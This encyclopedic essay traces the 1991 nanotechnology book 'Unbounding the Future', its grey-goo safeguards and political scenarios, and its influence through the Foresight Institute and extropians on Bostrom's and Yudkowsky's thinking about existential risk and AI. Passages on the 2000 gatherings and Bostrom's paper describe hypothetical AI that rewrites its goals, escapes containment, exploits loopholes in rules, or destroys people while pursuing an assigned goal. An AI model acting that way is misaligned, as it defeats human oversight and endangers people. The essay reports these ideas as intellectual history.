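# "Unbounding the Future" and its influence on thinking about existential risk and AI safety

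## What the book argued about a dangerous technology

*Unbounding the Future* is a popular book about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making things by placing each molecule exactly where a design specifies. William Morrow published it in September 1991. The title page credits "Eric Drexler and Chris Peterson, with Gayle Pergamit", and all three share the copyright. Drexler, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a visiting scholar at Stanford at the time. He and Peterson were married, and in 1986 they and the entrepreneur James Bennett had founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit meant to prepare society for nanotechnology.

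Drexler had introduced nanotechnology to general readers in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, of which he is the sole credited author. The 1991 book covers much of the same ground in plainer language, with many short fictional scenes, which makes credit hard to assign. The runaway replicator and both safeguards described below come from the 1986 book, as the Foresight Institute's own history, *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, shows. The later book adds a detailed picture of a factory with no self-replicating machines and four political scenarios for how the technology might arrive.

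### Assemblers, replicators and grey goo

The book's central device is the assembler. The opening chapter, *Looking Forward*, describes it as something like a molecular-scale industrial robot arm, driven by motors and controlled by a computer, that picks up molecular tools and applies them to a workpiece. Given the right raw materials, it could build almost anything, including more assemblers.

A replicator is a machine that can build a copy of itself. The sixth chapter, *Working with Nanotechnology*, includes an estimate of how fast one could multiply. A machine of about a billion atoms, with arms that each place about a million atoms a second, would copy itself in under 15 minutes. At that pace, forty doublings would take ten hours and turn one machine into roughly a trillion. The replicator in this example floats in a bath of special chemicals and stops when they run out.

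Grey goo is the disaster that follows if a replicator can work without a chemical bath. Drexler had warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and prefer the name "global ecophagy".

### From accidents to abuse

Drexler and colleagues begin chapter 12, on safety, by arguing that in a competitive world someone will almost surely build any affordable technology with large commercial, medical and military uses, unless civilisation collapses. They then ask whether well-meaning but fallible people can use such a technology safely, and answer with "a clear yes". When they ask whether anyone can keep the peace, they offer only "an apprehensive maybe".

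"Unbounding the Future" begins its case that technology can improve safety with ordinary accidents, working backwards from an oil spill. Fine machinery could clean the beach, and cheap equipment stockpiled along shipping routes could scoop up the oil before it got there. Layered, self-sealing hulls could keep the oil in the tanker, and refining at the wellhead combined with deep pipelines could make the tanker unnecessary. More generally, the book argues that poverty and crude technology push people into running dangerous plants, while wealth lets them afford safer ones. It cites the longer lives of people in richer countries, despite cars and pollution. That record is decent evidence about frequent, visible accidents that people learn from, but little evidence about a rare accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

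*Unbounding the Future* separately considers a "Star Trek scenario", named after an episode of the television series, in which someone designs a bacterium-sized omnivorous machine that can copy itself in the wild, and the clock meant to switch it off fails. The book argues that the real mistake was designing such a machine at all, and compares it to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch, when there was no good reason to install the dynamite. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, argues in the book that a machine that makes every part from whatever it finds in nature, as a bacterium does, is harder to design and wastes energy, when a factory could supply the parts. The book therefore proposes that designers make any replicator run only on fuel that is scarce or absent in nature. A machine that followed this rule could no more escape into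 the wild than a car could refuel itself from tree sap, because accidents can break machines but don't give them complex new abilities.

Unbounding the Future also makes a stronger claim, that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines at all. Chapter 6 illustrates this with Desert Rose Industries, an imaginary New Mexico factory where a couple run twelve vats of assemblers and prefabricated parts. Some machines make parts and others snap them together, but none copies itself. This is a good answer to grey goo, but a limited one, because the plant as a whole can still make more of its own production equipment and double its capacity in a few days, although doing so takes a building and its owners rather than a single microscopic machine. The same chapter also gives replicators as one way to get the first factories going, after which the owners could discard them. If factories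 do start that way, the design rule matters most in the early years, when the builders know least.

The book's point about replicators was forgotten. When Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper on safe manufacturing in 2004, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) presented it as an admission by Drexler that self-replicating machines were not vital. Drexler had already said this in *Unbounding the Future* thirteen years earlier.

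"Unbounding the Future" calls abuse, rather than accidents, the chief danger. Cheap, fast production works just as well for weapons. A government could go from a working prototype to mass production in days, or build programmable "germs", and either could lead to war. The opening chapter illustrates this with a short story in which a billion tons of automated military hardware appears in coastal waters around the world and Singapore emerges as a superpower.

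"Unbounding the Future" is more concerned about governments than about terrorists. It points out that nerve gas is not hard to make, yet as of 1991 no terrorist had destroyed a city with it or credibly threatened to, and it concludes that terrorists' use of a harder technology should not be a primary concern. The Aum Shinrikyo sect's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 made the nerve gas example less reassuring. Once designs for many nanodevices are in circulation, the book expects that someone free to combine them would build a dangerous replicator, "if only out of sheer spite". The book had ruled out such goo as an accident, but rules of good design can't stop someone from making it deliberately.

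"Unbounding the Future" argues that regulation can delay the misuse of nanotechnology, perhaps for a long time, but assumes that someone will eventually get past both the law and arms control. The hope is that by then several decades of peaceful development, or a few years with help from smart machines, will have produced defences such as medical immune machines and "ecosystem protectors", their outdoor equivalent. The chief purpose of regulation is to gain time to build these. The book calls this by far the greatest challenge it discusses, and adds in brackets that any critic who finds it optimistic has failed to understand that passage. But it describes no such defence in detail, and military strategists in one of the next chapter's scenarios conclude that defences "seem possible in principle, but not in time".

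### The two safeguards

The first safeguard separates approved products from experimental devices. Once a regulator approves a new device, special-purpose machines can make it cheaply for anyone. Drexler had called this a "limited assembler system" in *Engines of Creation*. Neither the products nor the limited assemblers can copy themselves, so the public can have supercomputers and running shoes without handling a general-purpose machine. *Unbounding the Future* argues that the boundary should be loose enough that honest people have little reason to cross it.

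This works only if inspectors can tell what a device could do, including in combination with other approved devices, and if nobody finds a way to turn a limited assembler into a general one. "Unbounding the Future" also relies on Merkle's view that devices which can't replicate call for no more than normal concern. That view is hard to reconcile with the Singapore story, in which the billion tons of hardware didn't have to copy itself to be dangerous.

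The other safeguard is the sealed assembler laboratory. Researchers could build anything inside it, even something deliberately dangerous, and only information could come out. The small scale makes this plausible. A cubic micron, a thousandth of a millimetre on each side, has room for millions of components, so a few cubic microns make a large laboratory. For a micron-sized device, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick for a person, and a spark of static electricity can instantly incinerate the device. A developer in Texas could run experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine.

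The sealed laboratory guards well against accidents because its wall keeps matter in, but it guards against abuse only while every general-purpose assembler is inside such a laboratory. Customers can still leave with information such as a tested weapon design, which may be just what a hostile government with its own unrestricted assembler lacks. "Unbounding the Future" also promises customers the secrecy of a Swiss bank, and regulators hold the laboratory responsible for keeping matter in, not for what its customers learn. The book does argue that a clear boundary between legal and illegal workplaces makes illegal work easier to spot, which seems right for a country that can inspect its own territory.

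Both safeguards need international enforcement, and in chapter 11, on limits and side effects, the authors give a reason to doubt that it will last. A country that can make everything at home needs no imports or exports. Economic sanctions then have little force, and export restrictions do little to hamper a military build-up. Molecular manufacturing would weaken the ties of trade that hold nations together, and the authors say outright that controlling molecular manufacturing depends on those ties. They offer no solution. (The split between products and the machinery behind them did survive: Freitas and Merkle list it among the guidelines that the Foresight Institute's circle completed around 2000.)

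### Four scenarios and a planning rule

Chapter 13 turns from rules to politics and uses scenario planning. Stewart Brand, who edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, explains in the foreword that correct prediction is impossible, so planners write several divergent stories and look for strategies that work in all of them. The chapter's four stories all start from the conventional expectations of 1991, with little technical change, mounting environmental trouble and loosening Cold War alliances, and then introduce primitive assemblers.

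In the first story, everyone welcomes nanotechnology, and environmentalists, industrialists, health advocates and the poor form a coalition behind it. Development races ahead in laboratories and hobby shops until a military research group builds a monster replicator, and "it eats everything, and we all die". "Unbounding the Future" calls this story absurd, partly because published warnings already exist, presumably including the book itself.

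The second story is about suppression. Arms-control groups, threatened industries and unions turn the public against nanotechnology, and legislatures pass laws that stop only the open research. Governments that can't be sure of one another start secret programmes, extremists start their own, and destruction arrives from an unexpected direction. The authors had made the same case in chapter 12, where they argue that each degree of success for a ban moves the work into worse hands: out of universities into corporate and military laboratories, then into classified programmes, and at last into the most repressive states. Only a total ban would succeed, and it would one day have to cover teenagers in garages. (A scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, had already been a high-school science-fair project.)

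"Unbounding the Future" compares nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, which spread from one country to two in forty-nine months and to three more in the next fifteen years, despite the exotic materials required. But five nuclear powers in about nineteen years is a slow spread for a plan meant only to buy time, so the example also lends such a plan some support. The book's main objection to a ban concerns who would do the research in the meantime.

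The third story has no villain. An isolated, defensive Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps the details proprietary. Europe copies the secrecy to stay competitive, and the United States follows a year later with Department of Defense money. All three are still formally or informally allies, but military planners have to consider capabilities more than intentions, and their war games show that whoever leads could safely strike first. The story breaks off in mid-sentence, with negotiations and weapons development advancing at about the same pace. The lesson is that commercial rivalry and secrecy can produce an arms race among countries that have no quarrel worth fighting over.

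*Unbounding the Future* favours the last of its four stories. In it, research groups publish openly, and classified programmes fall behind because their scientists can't exchange information as freely. Joint research also lets the participants inspect one another's work. The industrial democracies hold a decisive lead and tighten controls on what reaches the remaining dictatorships. This story is the least convincing. It assumes that the people who take nanotechnology most seriously will be the most inclined to cooperate, because they expect plenty for everyone, but the strategists in the third story take it just as seriously and "come away shaken". It also relies on controls on technology transfer, which closely resemble the export restrictions that the book expects to lose their force.

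The timing of any of this is guesswork, so in chapter 4 *Unbounding the Future* advises readers to assume the technology is far off when counting on its benefits and right around the corner when preparing for its problems. The authors justify this rule with a proverb about hoping for the best and preparing for the worst. A better reason is that preparing too late may leave no second chance, which is worse than the effort wasted by preparing too early. The rule therefore holds up even if their estimate, that general-purpose assemblers would likely arrive in the early decades of the twenty-first century, is badly wrong.

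*Unbounding the Future* makes modest practical requests. Its afterword, *Taking Action*, calls new regulations and the lobbying of Congress premature and tells readers that the main task for now is to spread information. Chapter 12 argues that broad international regulation won't be possible until nanotechnology exists and people see its results. This leaves an awkward gap, since the dangers may be close while the international rules have to wait for the technology. The book relies on public opinion to fill that gap, arguing that a few thousand people ready to write to Congress in some crucial year could make the difference.

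### The first reviews

In a short notice on 2 September, the Publishers Weekly (1991) reviewer called the book a "premature sequel", complained that two-thirds of it consisted of scenarios, most of them "cloying", and said it failed to clarify the present science. The notice did not mention danger. The Kirkus Reviews (1991) reviewer was warmer, and though critical of the oversimplified technical descriptions, singled out the ethical discussions and "several sobering future-world scenarios". This reviewer agreed that the potential for new weapons called for public debate before the revolution took place. Both reviewers credited Peterson and Pergamit with a share in *Engines of Creation*.

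*Unbounding the Future* partly invited this reception. Its opening chapter says the book will dwell on the good and only outline the harm, because a society needs a picture of what it wants to achieve and because publishing exact accounts of how to abuse a technology would be unwise. The book describes cured colds and clean factories long before it discusses the dangers in chapter 12.

Person (1992), writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation, was the reviewer who did engage with the risk chapters. Person thought Drexler and colleagues "ably demolish most of the doomsday scenarios" but said too little about surveillance and about poor countries whose labour and raw materials nobody would need any more. Person's sharpest complaint was about the book's trust in international regulators. The world had largely missed Saddam Hussein's sprawling nuclear weapons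 programme, so Person found it "hopelessly naive" to expect anyone to stop weapons that could be built in a space far smaller than a school laboratory. Drexler and colleagues claimed only that regulation would buy time, not that it would hold for good, but it may not buy much time against a programme that inspectors cannot find.

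## How the Foresight Institute and the extropians spread these ideas

*Unbounding the Future* asked its readers to spread the word, and two groups with many people in common did much of this in the 1990s: the Foresight Institute and the extropians, a transhumanist movement that favoured rapid technological progress and overcoming human limits. The evidence for their influence is mostly meeting programmes and mailing-list messages, which show who knew whom and what they discussed. These records seldom show anyone reading the 1991 book, and when they mention a book, it is usually *Engines of Creation*.

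### The extropians

Extropianism started with the magazine *Extropy*. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Max O'Connor, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, founded it with a fellow student who wrote as T.O. Morrow. O'Connor, who came from Bristol, renamed himself Max More as a reminder always to improve. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, and More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996) defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other qualities. The Observer (1995) described the extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

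The extropian movement was small. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* counts 17 issues of the magazine between 1988 and 1996, and *The Extropian Creed*, a partly critical portrait, puts its subscribers at several thousand. Most of the arguing took place on the email list, which started in 1991.

The magazine covered nanotechnology almost from the beginning, and its second issue carried a column by O'Connor headed "Nanotechnology News". Extropians wanted to live much longer, become more intelligent and leave the planet, and Drexler had described machines that might help with all three. *The Extropian Creed* counts Drexler among the well-known names behind the movement, though this doesn't necessarily mean that he was a member.

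The extropians were less interested in the part of the book about regulators and arms control. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) advertised articles on abolishing income tax and "living free of state control" alongside those on nanotechnology and life extension. Later that year, in *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, More (1997) insisted that the movement's principles had never included libertarianism. Nick Bostrom, then a young Swedish philosopher, had asked whether extropians had to at least favor something like it. More was right about the wording of the principles, but the advertisement is probably a better guide to what subscribers liked. In the same thread, Bostrom argued for "transhumanism" as the general term for people with similar views, whether or not they were extropians.

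Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had both joined the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and Bostrom later hired Sandberg at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also names Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation*, among the institute's senior researchers, so he too ended up working for Bostrom.

There was just as much overlap with Foresight. J. Storrs Hall wrote six articles for *Extropy*, Nick Szabo four and Ralph Merkle two, and Foresight put all three on its programme in May 2000. Hall later became Foresight's president. Tom W. Bell, who used the pen name T.O. Morrow, became a law professor and was master of ceremonies at Foresight's gathering in September 2000.

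### The gatherings of 2000

Foresight held regular meetings for its Senior Associates, members who had committed to supporting it for five years. It planned a meeting for 200 people in Palo Alto on 19–21 May 2000, called "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity" after the 1986 book. The Singularity is a supposed point at which technology changes too fast to forecast, though the organisers thought some things could still be known about it (Foresight Institute, *Engines of Creation 2000*, 2000). In *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, Grigg (2000) forwarded the announcement to the extropians' mailing list, complained of missing everything "by being poor and living in Alaska", and hoped that "Eliezer" would report back, meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then 20 and a regular on the list.

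By this time AI was a major topic alongside nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists a session led by Peter Voss called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". Participants were to assume that human-level AI was possible and likely within 5 to 30 years. Such an AI could redesign itself, raise its own intelligence and rewrite its main goals, and Voss found it hard to see how anyone could "contain, control, or outsmart it". Participants were to discuss whether people could predict or guide those goals. Voss suggested starting from philosophy and psychology, by asking what values a rational AI would arrive at.

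Hall's session, "Machine Rights", was about the same problem. According to the notes for it, companies hire the best minds available to get around tax law, and very intelligent machines would find the loopholes in any rules people gave them. Hall wanted machines that would see for themselves why right is better than wrong, but admitted that moral philosophers could not agree on what ethics is. This problem, which does not involve nanotechnology, is recognisably what AI safety researchers now call alignment.

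Bostrom was scheduled to help run a session on robotics that connected nanotechnology with AI. The session notes describe how nanotechnology could supply enough computing power for human-level AI and new ways to scan the brain. They also include the question of whether a self-improving AI would rapidly become superintelligent or meet diminishing returns.

The links to the 1991 book are weaker. Pergamit was listed for three sessions, on evolutionary psychology, gift economies, and rights and responsibility, none of them about the dangers of nanotechnology. The closest link is a policy session called "Preventing Accidents and Abuse", which has nearly the same title as the book's safety chapter. Neil Jacobstein, chairman of Foresight's sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, led the session.

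The list shows planned sessions, and some may not have taken place. Foresight marked all of Pergamit's sessions as tentative, along with those of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and of Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. It did not mark those of Voss, Hall or Bostrom as tentative. Joy certainly attended, since photographs of him appear in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000).

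A new version of Yudkowsky's paper "Coding a Transhuman AI" appeared on 18 May, "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Foresight launched a news site, Nanodot, that month, and its first post announced the paper, according to the Foresight Institute's own history. On 27 July, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

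Six weeks later, Yudkowsky was scheduled to speak at the next gathering, on 8–10 September. According to the programme, Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), he would present a plan for making machine intelligence happen sooner, "because in his view we need it right now". Drexler was also due to speak, as were Vernor Vinge, the novelist credited there with coining "Singularity", and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, on freeing money from its chains. Pergamit, Peterson and Merkle were to lead the session for newcomers. This programme was also "subject to many changes".

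Thiel began matching donations to the Singularity Institute in December 2005, but a shared programme doesn't show that Thiel and Yudkowsky met there, let alone that a meeting led to the money. It does show that people who had come for nanotechnology were hearing a pitch for AI within weeks of the new institute's founding. Yudkowsky had been making a version of that pitch for years. In *Nanotechnology*, a message copied to the extropians' list, the 17-year-old Yudkowsky (1996) told someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that technologies for enhancing intelligence were "far more powerful".

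### Where Bostrom first presented existential risk

Bostrom's first paper on existential risk, meaning a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, also came out of a Foresight meeting. On 12 May 2001, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2001) told a mailing list that there was now "a presentable version" of the paper given at "the most recent Foresight gathering", and that it would be presented next at a conference in Berlin. In a notice on Nanodot, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom wrote that the paper was a "beefed-up version" of a talk given in a SIG meeting, a small side session for people with a special interest.

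Neither message names the gathering, though it was probably the one Foresight had planned for spring 2001. Bostrom hoped the paper might become a Foresight white paper and told Nanodot's readers that it emphasized destructive uses of nanotechnology. So Foresight gave Bostrom a first audience that already took such dangers seriously, but we can't tell from this which of Drexler's books, if either, shaped the argument.

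### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Joy (2000) describes Drexler's influence on him in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*. He read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and came away calm because the abundance it described seemed to be on its way. He spoke at Foresight's first conference in 1989. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon, and he moved on to other things. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy went back to *Engines*, was dismayed at how much he had forgotten of its long section on dangers, and found some of Drexler's safeguards naive.

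Joy gives *Unbounding the Future* one paragraph, in which he lists cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, and other benefits. He does not discuss its chapters on accidents, abuse and suppression. He writes that grey goo could follow from "a simple laboratory accident", but Drexler and colleagues had argued nine years earlier that sensible design would rule out such an accident. They may have been wrong, but readers of the essay would not learn that they had made this argument.

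Most of Joy's case does not depend on accidents, though. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so the harm from one mistake or attack can multiply. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and large facilities, but knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with these technologies, which would put it within reach of small groups. Joy also rejected the defence Drexler had proposed in *Engines*, an "active shield" of machines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy doubted that anyone could build one in time, and warned that it could attack the biosphere, like an immune system in an autoimmune disease. The only alternative Joy saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of technologies judged too dangerous and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

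*Unbounding the Future* had rejected a proposal similar to Joy's in 1991. Its chapter *Policy and Prospects* tells a story about suppression in which laws stop only the open research. But the ban in that story is "more a slogan than an enforceable policy", and Joy wanted enforcement. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings, and a code of ethics under which scientists would blow the whistle on one another.

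The disagreement is therefore about whether inspection could work, and Joy's own premises weaken the proposal. If a weapon needs no large facility and no rare material, inspectors have very little to look for. Joy conceded that the commercial and military uses of these technologies are hard to separate, and that companies would resist revealing their secrets.

Joy's main precedent for a ban offers evidence both for and against one. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme for years, much as one would expect from the suppression story in "Unbounding the Future". But most countries never built such weapons, and hardly anyone has used them. A ban that reduces the number of dangerous programmes is useful even if it misses the worst one, unless a single hidden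 programme is enough to destroy everything. Joy feared that it might be, and the book expresses the same fear.

### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight answered Joy with guidelines it had already drafted for developing molecular nanotechnology safely. Twelve people, including Drexler, Peterson, Bennett, Merkle and Jacobstein, had met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to write them, and were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared. Foresight discussed a revised draft with Joy at the May gathering and released the first public version on 14 June 2000. It may well have published the Guidelines sooner because of his essay.

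Many of the Foresight Institute's rules are technical. Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. They should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that nature doesn't supply, which is close to the design rule in the 1991 book. Designers can also keep the instructions outside the machine and broadcast them to it, so that a stray device lacks what it needs to copy itself. If a machine carries its own blueprint, the blueprint should be encrypted so that any copying error makes it unreadable, which prevents replicators from mutating and evolving. The list also includes built-in termination dates. These would be an odd choice as the only safeguard, because the book's example of a foolish safeguard was a clock that fails.

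The political proposals had changed more than the engineering. In their 1991 chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, Drexler and colleagues expected that preventing major abuse would take regulation, arms control and work against terrorism. The Monterey group preferred self-regulation modeled on biologists' rules for recombinant DNA, and declined to endorse any treaty. It argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it.

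That argument also counts against voluntary guidelines, since guidelines that 99.99% of laboratories follow leave exactly the same 0.01%. Foresight could reply that under its approach the responsible laboratories would stay ahead and could build defences. Merkle made nearly this case in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), calling for vigorous research in democratic countries to pre-empt secret work by undemocratic regimes. But this reply depends on the defences working, which Joy denied they would, and the 1991 book had also been vague about them. In Joy's favour, the Guidelines themselves acknowledge that moral repugnance may have slowed the development of biological weapons, even though such weapons are fairly easy to make.

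The two sides disagreed less in person than in print. At the May session Joy made several suggestions, including that developers should have to carry insurance, and Jacobstein worked the feedback into the published version. Requiring insurance is sensible for ordinary accidents, but it can't do much about the loss of the biosphere. Joy's own essay had implied this by citing an argument that no developer could ever bear the cost of that risk.

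Jacobstein (2006) eventually addressed the autoimmunity objection in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, conceding that attackers could turn an artificial immune system against what it protects. Jacobstein argued that bodies have the same weakness and that immune systems are still worth having, provided that engineers add redundant layers and keep improving them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an autoimmune disease kills one patient, while a similar failure in an artificial immune system could harm the only biosphere we have.

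### Critics of the lineage

Some critics object to the whole circle rather than any one proposal. A paper in the National Academy of Engineering's *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) complained that such advocates used nanotechnology as "a buzzword for a radically transformed humanity".

The best-known recent version is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, funders and a utopian goal, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and have driven the race to build general AI while drawing attention away from the people AI already harms. The science journalist Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that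 technology billionaires' hopes for superintelligence, immortality and space settlement rest on poor science and help justify the billionaires' power.

The critics are plainly right that the groups shared people, as Foresight's programmes show. They also have some ugly evidence on eugenics. *The Extropian Creed* reprints an exchange in which someone says they would not compare the poorest people to failed strains of reptile, and the roboticist Hans Moravec replies, "But I would." In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message to the extropians' mailing list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

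In 2023, when the acronym was already circulating, the sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied that it lumps together people with opposed politics, including left-wing transhumanists, and treats them rather like a conspiracy. Events in 2000 partly support them. Within a few months, Foresight gave a platform to Voss, who feared runaway AI, to Yudkowsky, who wanted AI sooner, and to Joy, who wanted development to stop. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom defends transhumanism more narrowly, arguing that it doesn't depend on superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology being feasible. That may protect the philosophy, but it doesn't support forecasts that rely on those technologies.

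The criticism is more useful on how the circle tested its ideas than on where those ideas came from, because a risk can be real even if the idea of it has disreputable origins. People who pay to attend the same meetings and already agree that assemblers are coming are unlikely to press one another hard on whether assemblers can work.

### Foresight and AI today

Foresight long kept nanotechnology as its main subject and treated AI partly as a way to develop it. Its 2010 conference was about how molecular manufacturing and general AI might help each other, and a May 2017 workshop was titled "Artificial Intelligence for Atomic Precision".

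Foresight has since made AI safety a programme of its own. In 2025 it was funding research on AI safety in areas such as computer security, neurotechnology and cooperation among many AI systems, and it has been setting up hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer researchers workspace and computing. It now employs a manager for its Berlin "AI Node" and has been looking for a part-time administrator to run the computers there. Its interest in security goes back at least to a session planned for May 2000, called "Computer Security: We're Not Even Close".

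## How the argument passed from nanotechnology to AI

Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002 and confirmed in the acknowledgements that he had presented an earlier version at Foresight's April 2001 gathering. The paper lists both nanotechnology and AI as dangers and cites his sources for each.

### Bostrom's list of disasters

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and existential risks are at the extreme of both scales. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but not existential, because people could eventually rebuild. People usually learn to handle dangers by trial and error, but that can't work for existential risks because humanity couldn't recover from the first error.

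Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for having far greater abilities and much longer lives. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that slowly and irreversibly loses whatever was worth having. The scheme has a transhumanist premise, since a world of contented people whose technology had permanently stopped advancing would count as a disaster.

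Bostrom lists the bangs roughly in order of probability, but offers the order only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Accidental grey goo is sixth because careful engineers could prevent it, though Bostrom warns that military pressure could make them less careful.

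In the short entry on AI, Bostrom says that people might give the first superintelligence a goal that leads it to destroy them. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. He lists superintelligence again among the shrieks, because a small group that controlled the first one could impose its values on everyone else.

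Bostrom cites three works by Drexler: *Engines of Creation*, the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) and a short Foresight paper, *A Dialog on Dangers* (1988). He does not cite *Unbounding the Future*. Like the 1991 book, he ranks abuse above accidents as a danger, but for this he cites *Engines*, Robert Freitas and another Foresight paper. He also cites *Engines* for the sealed assembler laboratory. Drexler's ideas clearly reached the study of existential risk, but there is no sign here that they did so through the 1991 book.

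Bostrom's policy advice is harsher than anything in that book. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet and that other laboratories are close behind. Countries would have to limit the use of assemblers until someone had deployed a reliable defence. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, the others should use force, even if it had attacked nobody. Drexler and colleagues had no answer to a country that refused. Bostrom's answer has a drawback, because a government that expects such a strike has good reason to hide its programme and speed it up.

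His other main proposal, differential technological development, is easier to accept. Because bans can be evaded, he wants governments and funders to try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protective ones arrive first. In biology this means developing vaccines and sensors ahead of new weapons. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book, but it is already in the 2002 paper. Sandberg gives the example that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages, and that inventing them first could have spared the Americas terrible epidemics.

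### The race to beat nanotechnology

Bostrom applied the same idea to superintelligence and concluded that it should come before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, but if it comes first and works as intended, it can help design defences against nanotechnology. That would shorten the period in which people can build destructive replicators but can't stop them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, and some people might prefer to reach superintelligence that way.

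Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion several years earlier. In a later essay, *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether attack or defence would have the advantage once nanotechnology existed. Some technophiles talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. He decided to go "full steam ahead" on AI so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had been planning to go full steam ahead anyway, "but now, with a different reason".

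Messages from the time support this account. In late 1998 Yudkowsky told the extropians' list that he was in a hurry "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He said he wouldn't try to slow them down, because that would only put the technology in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. "Unbounding the Future" had made essentially the same objection to a ban in 1991. In a message that den Otter (1999) quoted the following March, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected war with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself past human level.

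Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, based a strategy on these dates, with nanotechnology as the "primary deadline". He started from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015 and, allowing for recent progress, gave it at least even odds of arriving by 2010. He estimated that at the pace of work in 2000, AI would take until 2020 and uploading, the copying of minds into computers, until 2040. He thought uploading could not be ready in time but AI might be, with enough money and programmers, so he set a target for AI of 2010, preferably 2005.

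Drexler clearly influenced Yudkowsky, who names *Engines of Creation* and hopes to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI". But Yudkowsky admits that he can't find any explanation of what stages nanotechnology would go through or how long its software would take to write, so the basis for a deadline accurate to within a few years is weak.

In January 2001, in a reply on the extropians' list, Yudkowsky (2001) called AI "much less risky than nanotechnology" and set out humanity's chances as a product:

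P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first builders get it right)

"Friendly AI" was his term for AI that reliably acts for people's benefit. The formula sets the chance of survival at zero if nanotechnology comes first, because he could see no outcome then but a short war.

But haste affects more than one of these factors. A group that races to finish by 2005 is more likely to come first but has less time to get its AI right. If people have a 50% chance of surviving nanotechnology unaided and then, with more time to prepare, an 80% chance of surviving superintelligence, their overall chance is 40%. If rushing cuts the chance of surviving superintelligence to 40%, their overall chance is no higher, even if the AI then removes all danger from nanotechnology.

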